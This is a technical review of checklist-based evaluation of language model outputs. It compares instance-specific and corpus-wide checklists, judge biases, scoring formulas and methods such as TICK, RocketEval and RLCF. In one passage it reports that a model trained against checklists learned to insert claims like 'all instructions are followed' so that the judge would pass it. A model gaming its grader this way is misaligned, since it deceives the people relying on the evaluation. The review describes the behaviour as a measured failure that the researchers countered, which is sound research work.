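# Checklist-based evaluation of language model outputs: instance-specific and corpus-wide checklists

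## What a checklist evaluation is, and the two kinds of checklist

A checklist evaluation measures the quality of a text with a list of short, mostly yes-or-no questions. A language model answers each question about the text, and the share of "yes" answers is the score. The method is meant for text with no single right answer, such as summaries, medical notes or a chatbot's replies. Human graders can judge such text, but they are slow and expensive. Older automatic measures such as ROUGE count the words a text shares with a human-written reference, and they match human judgments poorly, as Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) point out in *CheckEval*.

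### LLM judges and their faults

An *LLM judge* is a language model that grades text. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the two common ways of using one. In single-answer grading, the judge reads one output and gives it a score, often from 1 to 5. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one or declares a tie. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, so ten systems make 45 pairs per prompt and twenty make 190. Single-answer grading needs only one judgment per output, but it can miss small differences, and Zheng and colleagues expected its scores to shift more when the judge model changes.

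A single rating criterion can cover several qualities. Fluency, for instance, includes grammar, formatting and readability, and a judge that must combine these into one number has no guidance on how to weigh them. The difference between a 3 and a 4 is also undefined. Lee and colleagues suspect that these gaps explain why judges agree so little. They had twelve judge models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, rate the same news summaries with G-Eval, a widely used rating prompt. Agreement between the judges was 0.09, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

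Newer models still disagree in this way. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, built synthetic cloud systems with known security weaknesses and assembled 24 correct and 48 flawed reports on them. When a report needed 5 out of 5 on a generic scale to pass, Claude Haiku 5.5 passed 12.5% of the correct reports, Sonnet 5.5 passed 56.2% and Opus 5.5 passed 79.2%. When the models used six hand-written yes/no items per system instead, each passed at least 95.8% of the correct reports. But when they used twelve items per system written by Opus 5.5, each passed at most 4.2%, mostly because the items required things the task had not, such as a recommended fix. The three models agreed closely with one another on that list too, even though they wrongly failed nearly all the correct reports.

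Pairwise comparison has a different fault, *position bias*, which means that the judge favours an output because of where it appears in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers in both orders and got a consistent verdict only 65% of the time. To correct for this, they ran each comparison in both orders and counted a win only if both runs agreed, which doubles the number of calls. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured the bias in 21 judges as the distance between 50% and the share of wins that go to the first position. It ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for the small Qwen 3 8B, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.004 and GPT-5.4 at 0.083. Some strong judges show almost no position bias, but a user cannot assume this of any particular judge.

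A model's position bias can even change direction. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used pairs of news summaries, the same model chose the same position in both orders 300 times, and 273 of those times it chose the second position.

Comparing answers also makes judges more sensitive to style. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, took the answer a judge had rated lower, rewrote it in a more assertive, wordier or more flattering tone, and ran the evaluation again. The preference flipped in about 35% of pairwise comparisons, compared with 9% when the judge scored each answer separately. The judges were Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, so the figures may not hold for newer ones.

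Zhou and Tan (2026), in *AutoChecklist*, a software library that implements many of the published methods, say that yes/no answers avoid both position bias and the subjectivity of ratings. But a checklist avoids position bias because the judge sees one output at a time, which is also true of a 1-to-5 rating. The case for yes/no items over ratings therefore has to depend on clearer criteria and better agreement.

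### Items, weights and pass rates

In the notation of Zhou and Tan, a checklist is a set C = {q₁, …, qₙ} of yes/no questions about a *target*, the text under evaluation. The target responds to an *input*, which is an instruction or task such as "Write a haiku about autumn". Each question is an *item*. All items must point the same way, so that "yes" means better quality; "Does the poem contain a cliché?" would have to become "Is the poem free of clichés?" A text passes an item when the judge answers "yes", and its score is the share of items it passes:

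pass rate = (number of items answered "yes") / n

Some methods give each item a weight, which in Zhou and Tan's library is a number from 0 to 100. The score is then

weighted pass rate = (sum of the weights of the passed items) / (sum of all weights)

The haiku request might get two answers. Poem A is about autumn, but its middle line has eight syllables. Poem B is a flawless haiku about spring. The answers, items and weights are invented for this example.

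| Item | Weight | Poem A | Poem B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the poem about autumn? | 100 | yes | no |
| Does the poem have three lines? | 90 | yes | yes |
| Do the lines have five, seven and five syllables? | 60 | no | yes |
| Does the poem contain a concrete image? | 50 | yes | yes |
| **Pass rate** | | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| **Weighted pass rate** | | 240/300 = 0.80 | 200/300 = 0.67 |

The two poems have the same plain pass rate. Poem A scores higher with weights, but only because the subject has more weight than the syllable count, and someone who cares more about form could reverse that. The list can also penalize what is arguably one mistake twice, since a poem of four lines would fail both the second and the third item.

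*Judge Like Human Examiners* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the same weighted fraction, with weights of 1, 2 and 3, but gives half credit when an answer covers a point only in part. A harsher alternative is to pass a text only if every answer is "yes". Both poems fail under that rule. Asgari and colleagues, who used it for their security reports, show how quickly it becomes stricter as items are added. If each of ten items wrongly fails 5% of good texts, and the errors are independent, only about 60% of good texts pass (0.95¹⁰). The same errors would lower the average share of items that good texts pass only from 1 to 0.95.

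A benchmark also needs one figure for a whole dataset, and there are two ways to get it. Suppose one output passes 3 of 3 items and another passes 5 of 10. Averaging per output gives (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. Pooling all the items gives 8/13, or 0.62, because the longer list now counts for more. Qin, Song and colleagues (2024), in *INFOBENCH*, a benchmark of 500 instructions with 2,250 items, chose to pool, and named the result the Decomposed Requirements Following Ratio (DRFR):

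DRFR = (number of items passed across all instructions) / (number of items across all instructions)

Averaging scores per instruction and pooling all items can give different results on this dataset, because the 248 hard instructions supply 69% of the items. They have 6.29 items each on average, compared with 2.74 for the 252 easy ones. A model that passed 90% of the items on every easy instruction and 60% on every hard one would score 0.75 with the average per instruction and 0.69 with pooling.

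The two calculations give the same number when every output is scored against the same list. They can differ only when the lists vary in length between inputs. The main division among checklist methods is whether they use the same list for every input.

### One test for the two kinds

The two kinds of checklist differ in whether the items change with the input. A person or a model writes an *instance-specific* checklist for one instruction or sample, and it applies only to outputs for that one. A *corpus-wide* checklist uses the same items to evaluate every output in the dataset.

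The haiku list is instance-specific because its item on syllables would be useless for a request to summarize a news article. The lists of Qin and colleagues are also instance-specific. Their list for an instruction to write a questionnaire for hotel guests has three items, including whether the text is a questionnaire at all. Their list for an instruction to write ten one-sentence hotel reviews in a fixed format has eight.

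An item from Lee and colleagues, "Are all words in the sentence spelled correctly?", applies to any summary of any article. Requiring every item to be this general excludes questions that apply only to some outputs. In *From Feedback to Checklists*, Zhou, Giorgi and colleagues (2025) built a shared list for AI-generated clinical notes. They kept only items that a judge could answer with yes or no for every patient visit, with no "not applicable" option, so they dropped an item on the plan for all chronic conditions.

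A corpus-wide checklist stays the same for every input within a task, but it may change from task to task. Lee and colleagues use different lists for summaries and for chatbot replies, and a separate one for each *dimension*, meaning a broad quality such as coherence or fluency. The items in each summary list stay the same whichever article is being summarized.

Published papers give CheckEval conflicting labels. Zhou and colleagues group it and another method, HypoEval, with work on checklists "specific to individual instructions or data samples". A year later, AutoChecklist, which has the same first author, Karen Zhou, lists CheckEval as "corpus-level"; HypoEval is not in its table. By the test above, the later label is right, and it fits HypoEval too. In *HypoEval*, Li, Li and Tan (2025) derive one bank of criteria for each dataset and quality, partly from 30 texts with human scores, and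 then apply a fixed selection of them to every new text. (Their judge scores each criterion from 1 to 5, so the result is a checklist only in a loose sense.) The earlier grouping may have arisen because both methods score each text separately, but all checklist methods do that.

Other papers use different terms. Yu and colleagues contrast "task-level rubrics" with "question-aware checklists", reserving the word "checklist" for the instance-specific kind. Zhou and Tan call both kinds checklists and divide them into five subtypes according to how the items are created.

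### How researchers test an evaluation method

The most common way to check a method that scores texts is to compare its scores with human scores. For summaries, the standard dataset is *SummEval* by Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in which 16 models each summarized 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowd workers scored each summary from 1 to 5 on four dimensions: coherence (the structure of the whole), consistency (agreement with the facts in the article), fluency (the quality of single sentences) and relevance (the choice of important content).

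These comparisons use three correlation coefficients, all ranging from −1 to 1. Pearson's r measures how closely the method's scores and the human scores follow a straight line. Spearman's ρ is the same calculation on ranks, so it reflects only the order of the texts. Kendall's τ also concerns order. Leaving ties aside, it is the share of text pairs that the method and the humans put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite order.

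None of the three falls when a judge is uniformly too generous. For example, pass rates of 0.90, 0.92 and 0.94 correlate perfectly with human scores of 1, 3 and 5. An average error is therefore useful as well, and Zhou and Tan report one after converting pass rates to the human scale (pass rate × 4 + 1). On that scale, the pass rate of 0.90 becomes 4.6, while people gave the same text a 1.

Correlations from different papers are often not comparable, even on the same dataset. Fabbri and colleagues compute theirs between systems, using one overall score for each summarization model, whereas Lee and colleagues compute theirs summary by summary, so errors on single texts don't average out. Li and colleagues also note that the dataset's human scores for consistency and fluency cluster near 5, which leaves few differences in rank for any method to reproduce.

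Agreement between judges is a separate matter, and the raw percentage of identical answers is a poor guide to it. Suppose two judges each answer "yes" to 90% of items, at random. They will still give the same answer 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If the two judges agree on 90% of items, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44. The correction can be large. Norman and colleagues found that about 85% agreement with human verdicts on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers, corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha extend the idea to more than two judges.

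Human ratings are also an imperfect standard. Agreement among the three SummEval experts was only 0.41 at first, and rose to 0.71 after a second round in which they revisited their outlying scores and could see each other's. The crowd workers' average scores had almost no correlation with the experts'. High agreement also doesn't show that the judgments are right. In Norman and colleagues' study, Qwen 3 8B had the strongest position bias of any judge but also reproduced its own verdicts most reliably.

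When people have only said which of two answers they prefer, researchers measure a checklist method's accuracy on these preference pairs. The method scores each answer separately and counts as correct when the preferred answer scores higher. RewardBench, a common source of such pairs, has 2,981. Checklists tend to produce ties because they allow few distinct scores. A list of four unweighted items, for example, has only five possible pass rates. Zhou and Tan count ties separately from wins and losses.

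Such results should be compared with the judge's accuracy without a checklist. In Norman and colleagues' direct pairwise tests, the 21 judges matched the RewardBench preference in 83% to 96% of cases. On JudgeBench, a harder set in which one answer is objectively correct, GPT-4o scored 67% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 96%. A checklist that improves GPT-4o's verdicts may therefore help a newer model much less.

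## A checklist for each instruction: InFoBench, Check-Eval and TICK

People wrote all the items in InFoBench. For each instruction, Qin and colleagues had one subject expert break the request into yes/no questions and a second expert check them. They kept an instruction only when both experts agreed that every item was clear and covered a single requirement. The items are strict. If one of the ten hotel reviews runs to two sentences, the response fails the item that requires one-sentence reviews. (*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) mistakenly gives the number of items as 2,500 instead of 2,250.)

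To test whether such items help people agree, Qin and colleagues asked three experts to grade five models' responses to 50 of the instructions, always first with a rating from 1 to 5 and then with the items. They used each set of grades to decide which of two models had done better on an instruction, with ties allowed. Agreement between the experts, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.28 for the ratings and 0.53 for the items. Some of the gain may come from the order, because the experts already knew the responses when they graded the items.

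The experts' work took 24 hours and cost $1,416. GPT-4 did the same job in an hour for $19.40 and matched the experts' majority verdict 89% of the time, compared with 84% for crowd workers. Qin and colleagues therefore used GPT-4 to judge six models on the whole benchmark. The models' DRFR, a pooled pass rate, ranged from 78.4% for Vicuna 13B to 89.4% for GPT-4 Turbo. The models did worst on items about numbers, such as word counts, and about the kind of language to use.

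Pooling also affected the ranking. Claude 2.1 passed 87.9% of the hard items but only 82.9% of the easy ones, and its overall DRFR of 86.4% put it third. If the two sets were weighted by their number of instructions instead, it would score 85.4% and come fifth, behind Gemini Pro and Llama 2 70B.

The items in InFoBench cover only what the instructions explicitly ask for. Qin and colleagues left out truthfulness and harmlessness, so a response could pass every item and still be false. They also said that writing the benchmark by hand had kept it small, and suggested automating the writing.

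### Language models take over the writing

For *WildBench*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) collected 1,024 difficult requests from logs of real chatbot conversations and had GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus suggest checklist items for each. They combined the suggestions into a list of five to ten items per request and reviewed the lists by hand. They used two models to reduce the risk that a judge would favour responses like its own.

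One user wanted a poetic essay of more than 1,200 words on the G20 summit, with plenty of data and some references to ancient Indian history. Lin and colleagues print six checklist items for this request. Five restate something the user asked for, and the sixth covers whether the essay has a clear and logical structure, which the user didn't mention but would presumably want.

Instead of computing a pass rate, WildBench's judge, GPT-4 Turbo, reads the checklist and then either scores the response from 1 to 10 or picks the better of two responses. The judge can therefore give some items more weight than others, but it can also ignore them. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a judge that found that a response lacked the complete piece of code the checklist required, but chose that response anyway because the explanation was better.

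Checklists made little measurable difference in WildBench. Lin and colleagues compared the models' average scores with their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. The Pearson correlation was 0.905 without checklists and 0.925 with them. In the paper's main results, the correlation with checklists is 0.940, which differs from 0.925 by almost as much as the checklists added.

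### Check-Eval: items from another text

A summary has to reflect its source, so a checklist for judging it can draw on that source as well as on the instruction. *Check-Eval* (Pereira, Assumpçao and Lotufo, 2024), a different method from Lee and colleagues' CheckEval, takes this approach. In its *reference-guided* variant, a language model writes an item for each main point of a source or reference text, and a judge then checks which of these points the candidate text contains. For a passage on climate change, one item is whether the summary says that human activities have been the main driver since the 1800s.

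This measures *recall*, the share of the reference's points that the candidate covers. It can't catch additions, because a summary with every main point and one invented claim would still pass every item. The *candidate-guided* variant works the other way round: the items come from the candidate, and the judge looks for them in the reference. An invented claim then becomes an item that the reference fails. This measures *precision*, the share of the candidate's points that the reference supports. The usual way to combine the two is the F1 score:

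F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the third variant, *criterion-guided*, the model writes the items using only the definition of a quality such as coherence. The judge then answers the items using both the source and the candidate.

Pereira and colleagues tested the first two variants on 32 pairs of Portuguese legal documents that legal experts had scored for similarity. GPT-4 Turbo wrote and answered the checklist items. The overall Pearson correlation with the experts' scores was 0.56 for the reference-guided lists, 0.62 for the candidate-guided ones and 0.58 for their F1 score. The dataset also includes automatic similarity labels, which correlate with the experts' scores at 0.45. With only 32 pairs, the 95% interval around 0.62 runs from about 0.35 to 0.80, which is too wide to rank the variants or establish that they beat the automatic labels.

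On SummEval, Pereira and colleagues used the criterion-guided variant, with GPT-4 both generating the checklists and applying them. They report an average Spearman correlation of 0.62 with human scores, compared with 0.51 for G-Eval. The 0.62 is higher than Check-Eval's correlation on any of the four dimensions because they averaged the human scores across dimensions before correlating them. The plain mean of the four correlations is 0.54 for Check-Eval and 0.52 for G-Eval. Check-Eval correlated better with human scores on consistency and fluency, and G-Eval on relevance and coherence.

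For SummEval, GPT-4 wrote one list per dimension from the dimension's definition and applied it to every summary. These lists are corpus-wide, so the legal test is the only evidence for Check-Eval's instance-specific variants.

### How TICK works

TICK, which Jonathan Cook and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs no second text. The description below relies on later papers that implement or test the method, not on the original paper. Furuhashi and colleagues reprint its prompt, and Zhou and Tan include a version in their library. The procedure has three steps:

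1. A language model receives the instruction and nothing else. It first analyses the instruction and then writes a list of yes/no items. An item may restate an explicit request or add a criterion that is "generally sensible" for that kind of task. The prompt asks for at least two items and no more than eight in most cases.
2. A judge reads a response to the instruction and answers each item. In Zhou and Tan's library it can answer all the items in one call or take them one at a time.
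3. The score is the plain pass rate, with no weights.

The model that writes the list isn't given any responses, so one list works for every response to the same instruction. The method also needs no reference answer, so it can be used for almost any request. Zhou and Tan's version, with GPT-5 as the judge, gave the preferred response the higher score in 75 of 100 RewardBench pairs.

Lists can exceed the upper limit of eight items. When Furuhashi and colleagues ran the prompt with GPT-4o on 754 instructions, the lists averaged 4.9 items, but the longest had ten. They also had to leave out the prompt's worked examples because the original paper doesn't specify them, so their results may differ from the original's.

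Cook and colleagues also used the lists to improve responses. According to Furuhashi and colleagues, a model wrote a response, and then over several rounds a judge checked it against the list and the model revised it. A list is more useful for revision than a single rating because it shows the model which requirements it missed.

### What the instruction alone can't supply

Consider this invented instruction: "In exactly three sentences, tell a ten-year-old who first climbed Mount Everest and in what year. End with a question." Suppose a model responds: "George Mallory was the first person to climb Mount Everest. He reached the top in 1924. Would you like to climb a mountain that high?" A list in the style of TICK might look like this:

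| Item | Where it comes from | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the response have exactly three sentences? | explicit | yes |
| Does it name who first climbed Mount Everest? | explicit | yes |
| Does it give the year of the climb? | explicit | yes |
| Does it end with a question? | explicit | yes |
| Are the words simple enough for a ten-year-old? | implied | yes |
| Are the facts correct? | implied | no |

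The response is wrong. Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay made the first confirmed ascent in 1953, and nobody knows whether Mallory reached the top before he died on the mountain in 1924. The checklist doesn't contain the right answer, so a judge must already have this information to answer "no" to the last item. Otherwise, it will give the response a perfect score.

Even when the judge catches the error, the response still scores 5/6, or 0.83. A correct four-sentence answer would get the same score, although most people would consider it much better. Without the last item, which the instruction doesn't explicitly require, the error would not lower the score.

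One remedy is to have the model include the expected answer in the checklist. Furuhashi and colleagues tried prompting GPT-4o to take possible answers into account. For the derivative of 2x² + 5x, it wrote an item on whether the response had simplified the result to 4x + 5. With a plainer prompt, it only wrote items such as whether the response had applied the power rule correctly to 2x², which leaves the judge to work out the answer. But the expected answer comes from the model's own memory or reasoning, and if it is wrong, a judge following the list will fail correct responses and pass incorrect ones. Check-Eval's reference-guided lists don't depend on the model's knowledge in this way, but they require a reliable reference text.

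### How well model-written lists match human ones

Evidence is mixed on whether a model finds the right checklist items. Furuhashi and colleagues compared 158 items that GPT-4o wrote for InFoBench instructions with 116 of the human items. About 58% of the human items had a counterpart among GPT-4o's, and 66% of GPT-4o's had one among the human items. Items that only people wrote mostly concerned output format, while items that only GPT-4o wrote often covered things the instruction didn't state. These figures are rough because the 158 items came from six different prompts and were chosen for their effect on one small judge's scores.

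*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), a Meta benchmark with expert-written lists, used the F1 score for the same comparison. Precision is the share of the model's items that match a human item, and recall is the share of human items that the model found. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.64, and 0.79 after training on thousands of expert-written lists.

TICK itself did much worse in the test by Zhang and colleagues. Their benchmark has 1,147 pairs of responses, and their annotators also wrote their checklists from the instruction alone. TICK's lists had 6.3 items on average and recovered 26.3% of the human items, while 74.1% of TICK's items matched no human item. Its F1 score was about 0.25.

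Two differences explain much of the gap between 0.64 and 0.25. He and colleagues avoided ambiguous requests, and their experts mainly broke down what the user had explicitly said. Zhang and colleagues looked for requests with unstated requirements, and their annotators wrote those down too. A walking tour for elderly people, for example, should include rest breaks even if nobody asks for them. Zhang and colleagues also used a strict matching rule, under which two items matched only if essentially the same responses would pass or fail both. They call the share of unmatched items, 74%, the "hallucination rate", but an unmatched item can still be sensible. When they rated how necessary items were, only 17.9% of a sample of model-written items got the lowest rating, compared with 10.1% of the human-written ones.

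The missing items matter more than the extra ones. Zhang and colleagues had each judge choose the better response in every pair, first with no list, then with a list it had written, and finally with the human list. The table shows the percentage of correct choices for five of their seven judges.

| Judge | No list | Own list | Human list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
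| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

The judges' own lists in this table appear to come from OpenRubric, another prompting method, rather than from TICK, whose lists did worse with DeepSeek-v3.2, at 50.4%. The pairs are also unusually hard because Zhang and colleagues favoured cases where the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident. Some judges therefore did worse than chance without a list, and the human lists would probably help less on ordinary pairs. Still, GPT-4o-mini scored 27 points higher with the human list than with its own, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 22 points higher, so the gap was only slightly smaller for the stronger model.

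People also did badly with model-written lists. On a sample of 100 pairs, human graders chose correctly 92% of the time with human-written lists but only 61% with lists written by Gemini. The problem is therefore mostly in the lists, not in how the judges apply them.

In one case, a user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human-written list required the response to point out the missing rate and ask for it. The model-written list checked the arithmetic, so it favoured a response that assumed 3% over one that asked. Another user wanted code that would translate every possible database query from one language to another, which isn't feasible. The human-written list rewarded a response that admitted this, while the model-written list penalized it as incomplete. Requests that a model should refuse cause the same problem, because a list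 that takes the request literally fails a refusal. TICK with DeepSeek-v3.2 chose the correct response in only 32.5% of the safety pairs.

These criteria can be worked out from the instruction, as the annotators did, unlike the year of the first Everest ascent. But writing more lists doesn't seem to help models find them. GPT-4o-mini chose correctly 48.0% of the time with four sampled lists and 46.8% with 32. Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly 75.4% of the time with just two items from a human list, compared with 58.0% with its own full list.

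Showing the model examples of human-written checklists may help more. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-14B, write criteria for health questions and compared them with physicians' criteria. The two sets matched poorly when the model saw only the question, and matched better when it also saw what physicians had written for similar questions.

Some faults become apparent only when you see the responses. When He and colleagues trained a model to satisfy checklists, it began adding claims such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, which misled the judge into passing them. No instruction would have suggested checking for such claims, but after seeing the behaviour, He and colleagues added an item against them to every checklist. They also added an item that checked whether the response ended before it was complete.

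## Choosing and weighting the items for each instruction: RocketEval and RLCF

TICK generates its items from the instruction alone and weights them equally. Two methods from 2025, RocketEval and RLCF, also use a separate list for each instruction but change how the items are generated and weighted. RocketEval gives the model that writes the list a reference answer, uses a much smaller model as the judge, and replaces the judge's "yes" or "no" with a measure of its confidence. RLCF first shows the model that writes the list several responses of varying quality, so that it can identify how they fail, and gives every item a weight.

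### Why small judges are unreliable

In *RocketEval*, Wei, Wen and colleagues (2025) wanted to replace GPT-4o as a judge with models small enough to run on a single workstation graphics card. They first tested such models with an ordinary prompt, which asks for a short analysis and then a score from 1 to 10. On MT-Bench, people had compared pairs of responses and could declare a tie, so guessing would match the human verdict a third of the time. Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, matched it 37.9% of the time. GPT-4o matched it about 67% of the time, and people agreed with one another about 65% of the time.

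The small judges' weak point was writing the analysis. When Wei and colleagues gave them an analysis by GPT-4o and asked only for the score, Qwen2-1.5B's agreement with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on WildBench rose from 36.4% to 58.2%, close to GPT-4o's own 60.7% agreement with Claude.

To see what went wrong, the researchers had the judges answer WildBench's checklist items one by one, sampling several answers to each. Qwen2-1.5B contradicted itself within three samples on more than half of the items. A language model picks each word at random according to its probability, so when "yes" has a probability of 55% and "no" has 45%, repeated samples will often disagree.

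The judges' earlier answers also affected their later ones. Wei and colleagues put all the items into one conversation, filled in the earlier answers as all "yes" or all "no", and checked whether the next answer changed. The answer changed more often for items further down the list, and smaller models tended to be less consistent. The paper also calls this position bias, but here the term refers to an item's place in the list, not the order of two responses being compared.

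### How RocketEval works

The method has three steps:

1. GPT-4o reads the request, any earlier conversation and a reference response, and writes five to ten yes/no items. It does this once per request.
2. A small judge answers each item in a separate call, so its earlier answers can't influence it. The software reads the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the judge's next word and computes a graded answer: P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)).
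3. The response's score is the mean of its graded answers. If some responses to the same request already have scores, a fitted predictor can adjust this mean.

The prompt for the first step instructs GPT-4o to put the expected content into the items. For a question about a pressurized cylinder, one item asks whether the response gives the tangential stress as 375 MPa, so the judge only has to find that number in the response. Like Check-Eval's reference-guided lists, this approach depends on a reliable reference.

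Graded answers reduce the effect of items on which the judge is unsure. Suppose a list has three items, and the judge's graded answers are 0.95, 0.55 and 0.55 for one response and 0.95, 0.95 and 0.45 for another. If the judge gave only its likelier answer each time, the first response would pass all three items and the second only two. With graded answers, the second response wins with an average of 0.78 to 0.68. An item that leaves the judge unsure adds about half a point to either response, so it hardly affects the comparison. Graded answers don't help when the judge is confident and wrong.

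The predictor in the third step is an ensemble of decision trees. It learns, separately for each request, how the graded answers relate to scores from people or a stronger model. The final score mixes the two:

final score = (1 − α) × mean of graded answers + α × predicted score

The factor α is 1 when the existing scores are spread evenly over the scale and falls towards 0 as they bunch together, because a predictor can learn little from responses that all got the same score.

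Wei and colleagues report the item weights for a few requests. In the seven-item cylinder problem, equal weights would be 0.143 each. The item on radial stress gets 0.296, while the one on using the correct inner radius gets 0.069. In a medical case, the item on the correct diagnosis gets 0.637. An item's weight reflects how well it predicts the existing scores, which isn't the same as its importance. The researchers describe the inner radius as fundamental but easy to get right, and a response that got it wrong would also get the tangential stress wrong.

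### RocketEval's results and costs

The table shows how often five of the 13 small judges agreed with people on MT-Bench, in percent. The "six fixed items" are the same for every request and cover helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail.

| Judge | Ordinary prompt | Six fixed items | RocketEval, mean | RocketEval, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 37.9 | 43.9 | 57.9 | 57.3 |
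| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 31.1 | 46.5 | 60.7 | 60.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 32.6 | 36.5 | 33.6 | 41.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.6 | 46.9 | 63.8 | 62.9 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 57.8 | 53.1 | 63.2 | 64.2 |

RocketEval helped almost every judge, but not Llama-3.2-1B, which still did no better than guessing without the fitted predictor. The fixed list did much worse than the instance-specific ones, but it is a weak baseline because its items are as broad as the qualities they are meant to break down and contain nothing from a reference answer.

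Graded answers account for a good part of the gain. With yes/no answers, Gemma-2-2B's agreement drops from 57.9% to 49.6%, though some of that loss may come from ties. Answering the items separately matters less. Agreement is 55.9% when the model's earlier answers are in its context.

The fitted predictor didn't reliably help. It raised agreement for five of the 13 judges and lowered it for eight. Lee and colleagues also found no benefit from fitted weights in CheckEval. One likely reason is too little data. On another benchmark, Arena-Hard, Wei and colleagues fitted the predictor on responses from ten models, so it had to learn the influence of five to ten items from about ten examples per request.

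On WildBench, the researchers ranked 12 models by each judge's average scores and compared the ranking with the one from human votes on Chatbot Arena. Gemma-2-2B's Spearman correlation was 0.965 with RocketEval and 0.818 with the ordinary prompt, while GPT-4o's was 0.979 with the ordinary prompt. The Kendall coefficients imply that Gemma-2-2B put 4 of the 66 pairs of models in the wrong order with RocketEval and 12 without it, compared with 3 for GPT-4o. WildBench's ordinary prompt already includes a checklist, so the presence of a checklist alone can't explain the improvement.

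These correlations look better than the 57.9% agreement on MT-Bench because errors on single responses average out over 1,024 requests. For instance, graded answers made no difference to Gemma-2-2B's ranking correlation, although they mattered a lot for single pairs. Wei and colleagues also chose models with clearly different human ratings, which are easier to rank. A small judge with RocketEval may therefore be good enough to compare models but still judge poorly which of two responses is better.

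The savings depend on how often the lists are reused. Grading one model's responses to all of WildBench with GPT-4o costs about $3.40 at 2024 prices. In RocketEval, GPT-4o writes the lists once for $2.87, and Gemma-2-2B then grades each model for about 2.5 cents of computing time. A thousand tests cost $3,400 with GPT-4o as the grader and $27.70 with RocketEval, but a single test costs $3.40 with GPT-4o and $2.90 with RocketEval.

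### Graded answers with newer judges

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well Qwen3 models matched GPT-4o's answers on single checklist items. On general requests, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy, with extra weight on mandatory requirements, was 51.8% when it wrote out its verdict and 76.6% when the researchers took whichever of "Yes" and "No" had the higher probability. The second method raised Qwen3-8B's score only from 88.8% to 90.7%. On science questions, the 8B model still improved a lot, from 0.61 to 0.76 on an F1 measure, while the 1.7B model stayed at about 0.45.

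Xie and colleagues turned the probabilities back into yes/no answers before scoring them, so this gain can't come from finer grades. Part of it may come from small models failing to write a usable "yes" or "no", which counted as invalid. A simple classifier that used the model's internal state as input did better still, with Qwen3-1.7B reaching 87.5% on the general requests, but it needed about 10,000 of GPT-4o's answers as training data.

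The argument for keeping the grades is that they preserve the order of the answers. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) points out that a binary verdict reduces the judge's probability to one bit, which creates many ties and discards most of the information about which answers are more likely to be right.

Not every judge makes these probabilities available. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 series returns probabilities for at most five candidate words, compared with twenty for the previous generation, and sometimes for only one. If "No" is missing from the list, a user cannot compute RocketEval's graded answer exactly. RocketEval avoids this problem by running open models. With a closed judge, a user can sample several answers and average them, but this costs more.

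### RLCF: items from responses that fail

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses checklists to train a model, a method called reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF). In reinforcement learning, a model produces responses and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The scores usually come from a reward model, trained on preference data to give each response a single number. RLCF takes the scores from a checklist instead.

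Viswanathan and colleagues compare two ways of writing the list. For a *direct* list, a model writes the items from the instruction alone, as in TICK. The researchers expected such lists to repeat the instruction and miss other requirements. For a *candidate-based* list, four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters first respond to the instruction. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then reads these responses, writes items for all the ways a response could fail, and gives each item an importance weight from 0 to 100.

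The researchers rated both kinds of list for 50 easy instructions in InFoBench, and GPT-4o rated both kinds for all 500. Items are "natural" if they follow from the instruction, "objective" if they are easy to verify, and "atomic" if each asks about a single thing. "Comprehensive" refers to a list's coverage.

| Measure | Researchers: direct | Researchers: candidate-based | GPT-4o: direct | GPT-4o: candidate-based |
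|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 85.1 |
| Objective | 88.5 | 91.9 | 88.9 | 89.7 |
| Comprehensive | 74.0 | 82.0 | 69.2 | 64.8 |
| Atomic | 68.0 | 90.0 | 98.6 | 99.0 |
| Better overall (%) | 38.0 | 56.0 | 40.6 | 51.2 |

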